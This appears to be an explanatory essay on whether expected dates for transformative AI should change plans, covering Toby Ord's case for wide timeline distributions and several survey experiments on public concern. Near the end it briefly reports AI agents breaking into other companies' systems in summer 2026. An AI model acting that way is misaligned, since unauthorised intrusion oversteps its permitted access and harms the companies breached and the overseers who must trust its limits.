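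Ord argues that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow range of dates, and that even forecasters known for early dates give wide distributions. A plan built around a single year therefore ignores most of what might happen. Officials could misuse this uncertainty by choosing whichever credible date suits them. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as before, because experts also find it credible that it won't. Officials could also wait for the experts to agree, but Ord expects the disagreement to last until there is only time for hasty measures.

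Ord recommends that governments and universities prepare more for early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they would be least prepared. But he suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting too heavily on an early date.

If advanced AI arrived late, the world would be different from today's. By 2035, other companies may lead the industry, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and unemployment may have changed what voters want. People who warned about AI may have lost their credibility after years without a disaster. Ord therefore advises them not to tailor every plan to the present government and companies, or to compromise their values to please whoever is in charge now.

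Ord also defends projects that take years to produce results, such as founding a research field, training students or writing a book. A book takes about five years to have much influence, counting the time to plan, sell, write and publish it. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving sooner than that, so he estimates that a book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He used to think there was no time for him to write another one, but now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

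Some critics accept the wide distribution but still want most people to concentrate on early arrival. They think early arrival would be more dangerous because there would be less time to prepare. They also think it would be easier to influence, because the companies and officials that matter would be much the same as today's and few other people are working on the problem. Finally, they expect work aimed at early arrival to remain useful if AI comes late, whereas a slow project would be useless if AI came before it was finished.

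The first of these claims can change Ord's calculation a good deal. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if AI arrives within five years and 5% if it arrives later. Early arrival then contributes 0.2 × 20%, or 4 percentage points of risk, and later arrival contributes 0.8 × 5%, also 4 points, so half of the risk comes from the 20% chance of early arrival. A book that takes five years to have influence can reduce only the other half, so it keeps 50% of its value instead of 80%. Ord partly allows for this by saying that the present shortage of people working on AI risk can matter more than the chance of finishing too late.

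But effort doesn't always achieve more where the danger is greater. If AI that arrived next year would cause a catastrophe whatever anyone did, extra work to prepare for it would be wasted. So the critics also need their claim about influence, which is truer for some people than for others. Someone who advises the present government can probably do more about the next three years than about the 2040s. A first-year student can do little about AI that arrives before she graduates, so she has good reason to plan for later dates. Some of the critics also expect AI earlier than Ord does, which explains part of their disagreement.

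### When a new date should change nothing

Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think attention to dates is mostly wasted. In their view the danger is already close enough to act on, and a good plan should work whether AI arrives somewhat earlier or later than expected. They complain that people abandon promising projects that would peak in 2029, forgetting that a project can do some good before it is finished and that AI has an even chance of arriving after the median date. The campaigners say these people then spend months looking for something quicker and end up with something worse. They add that talk of dates can frighten newcomers without giving them anything to do.

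They are right about small revisions. Ruth ranks AI above the pandemic as long as she gives it more than a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, so lowering her estimate from 50% to 45% doesn't change the ranking. A new date matters only when it changes which action is best, and most monthly news about AI won't do that.

Much smaller shifts in forecasts could change other decisions. A person choosing between a two-year course and a six-year degree might choose differently if their median estimate for AGI's arrival moved from 2035 to 2029. Defenders of forecasting also reply that most officials are not yet convinced that AGI could come within a decade, and that careful forecasts have already drawn some governments' attention to it. The campaigners would support their chosen policy on almost any timeline, so new dates understandably seem useless to them.

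### What theories of risk perception predict

Few people judge how urgent a risk is by multiplying probabilities. Psychologists have several theories of how a sense of urgency arises, which predict different effects when an expected date moves nearer.

Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman's construal level theory holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near events in concrete detail. An event can seem distant because it is far away in time or space, affects strangers or is unlikely. Ruth, a teacher, may think about "the future of education" if she expects AI to replace teachers in 2060, but she will think about her mortgage and her Tuesday class if she expects it in 2028. A nearer date should therefore make the risk more concrete, but not necessarily more frightening. When Ruth imagines how a machine would control a class of thirty teenagers, she may decide that the forecast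 is absurd.

The affect heuristic is the habit of judging a risk by how good or bad its source feels. In 2000, Melissa Finucane, Paul Slovic and colleagues found that people who read that a technology had large benefits also judged it less risky, though they had learned nothing about its risks. By this theory, an expected date should have little effect unless it changes what people feel. George Loewenstein and colleagues argued in 2001 that fear depends heavily on how vivid and how near an event is, and often only weakly on its probability. A nearer date should then increase worry if people believe the date and can picture the event.

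Slovic also studied why people fear some hazards more than others. In 1987 he summarised research in which people rated hazards on many qualities, most of which could be reduced to two dimensions. These were dread, which was high for hazards that seemed uncontrollable, deadly and catastrophic, and unfamiliarity, which was high for hazards that seemed new, hard to observe and slow to cause harm. The public's desire for strict regulation was much more closely related to dread than to unfamiliarity. An earlier date may make an AI catastrophe seem harder to control, but it doesn't make it more deadly. It also makes the harm less delayed, which if anything lowers unfamiliarity. Slovic's work therefore gives little reason to expect that an earlier date alone will make people demand regulation.

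### An experiment with four groups

The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested directly whether an earlier date makes people more concerned (*The Journal of Politics*; abstract in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, 2025). In March 2024 they surveyed 2,440 American adults, randomly assigned to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in jobs from software engineering to teaching and nursing, with the date given as 2026, 2030 or 2060. The fourth, a control group, received no date.

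| What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| When people expected jobs to disappear | At most slightly earlier after reading a forecast |
| Worry about job losses | Higher in the three forecast groups combined than in the control group, but generally no higher for nearer dates |
| Support for a universal basic income | No general increase with nearer dates |
| Support for limits on automation | No general increase with nearer dates |
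| Support for paying for job retraining | No general increase with nearer dates |

Even when Menon and Zhang combined the three forecast groups, they found no effect on policy preferences.

UC Merced's news article about the experiment, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), seems to contradict itself. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that only the group given 2060, the most distant date, was significantly more worried. The study's abstract supports the later statement, at least in that it denies that nearer dates generally raised concern. The first statement is best read as a loose description of the small increase in worry across all three groups, which came from reading about AI and jobs, whichever date they were given.

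The groups may have been too small for more than one of them to differ significantly from the control group. If each had about 610 people, a single group would have to differ from the control group by about 0.11 standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level, while the three groups combined would need a difference of only about 0.09. If every forecast raised worry by 0.1 standard deviations, the combined result would be significant, but each separate result might or might not be, by chance. The 2060 group may therefore have been no more worried than the others. To show that a distant date frightens people more, Menon and Zhang would need a significant difference between the 2060 and 2026 groups. Their article reports only that people given imminent dates were not significantly more alarmed than people given distant ones.

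Menon and Zhang suggest that the 2060 forecast may have worried people more because it was more believable. This fits the finding that people hardly changed their own expectations after reading a forecast, as if many had dismissed it. But the experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, and other evidence also raises doubts about the explanation. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that American adults surveyed in 2023 expected the first AGI in just two years. People who believed that would not have found a forecast for 2026 outlandish, unless they thought AGI would take a while to affect most jobs.

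The experiment is good evidence that reading an early date in a short text does little to increase worry. It is much weaker evidence about people who come to believe an early date, because the lack of change in participants' own dates suggests that few of them did. Ruth moved her median over months of reading, and nobody randomly assigned her to do it. Researchers could study people like her by surveying the same group repeatedly and checking whether those whose dates move nearer also become more worried. Menon and Zhang acknowledge that their single survey could not do this.

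The result for policy has more support. Zhang had already run three experiments on automation, described in Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019). Making people more aware that machines might take over work did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers. Zhang worked on both projects, so they are not fully independent. But Menon and Zhang also point to a larger literature in which making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily make them support policies against it.

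These findings are evidence against the idea that people treat a near danger as urgent and a distant one as someone else's concern. They are consistent with Slovic's account of dread and the affect heuristic, but they support it only weakly, because any theory in which a printed date matters little would predict the same results.

### The dates people already expect

People who already expect AI soon have no reason to be startled by a forecast that it will arrive soon, so the public's prior beliefs matter. In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed 1,026 adults in Sweden between June and October 2024. They had invited a random sample of 4,046, and about a quarter replied. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments and, for each yes, chose a time from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years".

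| Development | Share who expected it |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| Much better living standards | 40.3% |
| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that can do every type of job as well as people | 28.4% |

People expected the medical breakthroughs in six to ten years, but expected machines that could do every job to take more than twenty. Oddly, more of them expected uncontrollable superintelligence than machines that could do every job. Some may have thought, reasonably, that a machine could escape human control even if it couldn't do some jobs, such as roofing. Others may have answered each question without comparing it with the rest.

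Fors Connolly and colleagues used a statistical model to group respondents by their answers, leaving out the question about jobs. In the largest group, about 47% of the sample, 96% expected medical breakthroughs and only 11% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. In the second largest, 42% of the sample, 81% expected medical breakthroughs and 65% expected uncontrollable superintelligence. The remaining 11% of respondents expected little from AI, good or bad. People with more education were more likely to be in the largest, most optimistic group. The results show what people expected, but not how much it worried them or how urgently they wanted something done.

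The Swedish date for machines that can do every job is at least ten times as far away as the American date for AGI. The gap probably comes more from differences between the questions than from differences between the two countries. The Americans expected AGI in two years but "human-level AI" in five, so they seem to have understood AGI as fairly modest. They also expected superintelligence in five years, as if they saw no gap between a machine that equals people and one that far surpasses them. People who answered "never" may also account for some of the difference. Fors Connolly and colleagues included them when calculating how many people expected each date. For its question about when AI would become sentient, the American survey took the median only of people who expected this to happen in the future. If its AGI dates also leave out people who answered "never", they make the public look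 more certain of early arrival than it was.

Expecting AI advances soon doesn't seem to have led people to treat AI as a high priority. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, including the United States. Respondents ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

### What changes concern, and what changes action

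Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use that survey as part of their evidence in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They want to find messages that will persuade the public to demand regulation of AI. Two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, and they say openly that they aim to mobilise people. They tested messages on 1,063 respondents and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people, while those about extinction did worst in every demographic group.

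Many people worry about losing control of AI when somebody asks them, but give the risk a low priority the rest of the time. In various polls, around 60% of people said they were concerned about it. Yet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through several famous warnings about extinction, then rose in late August 2025 after news reports linked chatbots to suicide. Three proposed explanations for the low priority are that people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

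The 1983 film *The Day After*, which showed the aftermath of a nuclear war, fits these explanations poorly. Trippenbach and colleagues count it as a success in changing public opinion, although it reminded viewers of death and showed something none of them had lived through. They reply that people knew the pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities. This may be true, but the explanation is hard to test if a writer can find something familiar in every message that worked. The Harvard talk about extinction also raised many newcomers' estimates of the risk.

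The message test can't show whether extinction was a weak theme because of its date. The messages differed in timing as well as subject, since harm to jobs and children is already visible and extinction is in the future. A fairer test of timing would describe the same harm with different dates, as Menon and Zhang did. The test also doesn't show which risk is greater, because a true message can fail to move people. A campaigner who switches to a message about jobs may win support for laws that do little about extinction.

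A much larger experiment varied what people read about AI's consequences instead of its timing. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Respondents read either nothing or an invented politician's statement that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced about the economic effects of AI and automation. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with those who read nothing.

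| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a concern |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 |

Among participants who read no statement, 64% already wanted politicians to intervene. The statements moved opinion in the expected directions, whereas Menon and Zhang's dates had not. This may be because a description of lost jobs and worse working conditions gives people more to react to than a year does. But Battiston and colleagues had almost five times as many participants, so they could detect smaller effects, and they asked about intervention in general. When they asked about particular policies, the pattern was less clear, and even the optimistic statement slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. People who want the government to act on AI may not have decided which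 policies they want.

About 43% of respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only around 3% of the sample went to the website and signed one. People who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three percentage points less willing to sign. The paper has not been peer reviewed, but its results suggest caution about surveys that measure only attitudes, because people can want a policy without feeling enough urgency to act.

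In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments, with 10,800 participants in total, in which people read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them more throughout. These results count against a frequent criticism of people who warn about extinction, that their warnings distract the public from harms AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or treating some groups unfairly.

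Worry about one danger therefore doesn't seem to crowd out worry about another, at least while people are taking a survey. Setting priorities does require trade-offs, because a parliament that spends a month on rules for superintelligence can't spend that month on rules for hiring software. The experiments don't show whether talk of extinction affects how lawmakers or charities divide their time and money.

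These researchers all collected their data before AI agents broke into other companies' systems in the summer of 2026 and OpenAI paused part of its training. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the Institute for Family Studies in January, describes a more recent poll. The institute, which had publicly warned against federal laws that would override state rules on AI, reports that Americans dislike both AI and the companies that make it. It had tried to word its questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that they favoured the industry. The poll is evidence of hostility, which people can feel towards a technology regardless of when, or whether, they expect it to transform their lives.

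Repeating Menon and Zhang's experiment now would better test the credibility explanation. People who have read about those break-ins may find a date two years away easier to believe than participants did in March 2024. But 2026 was one of the dates in the original experiment, and people who remember similar forecasts and still have jobs may trust the next one less.
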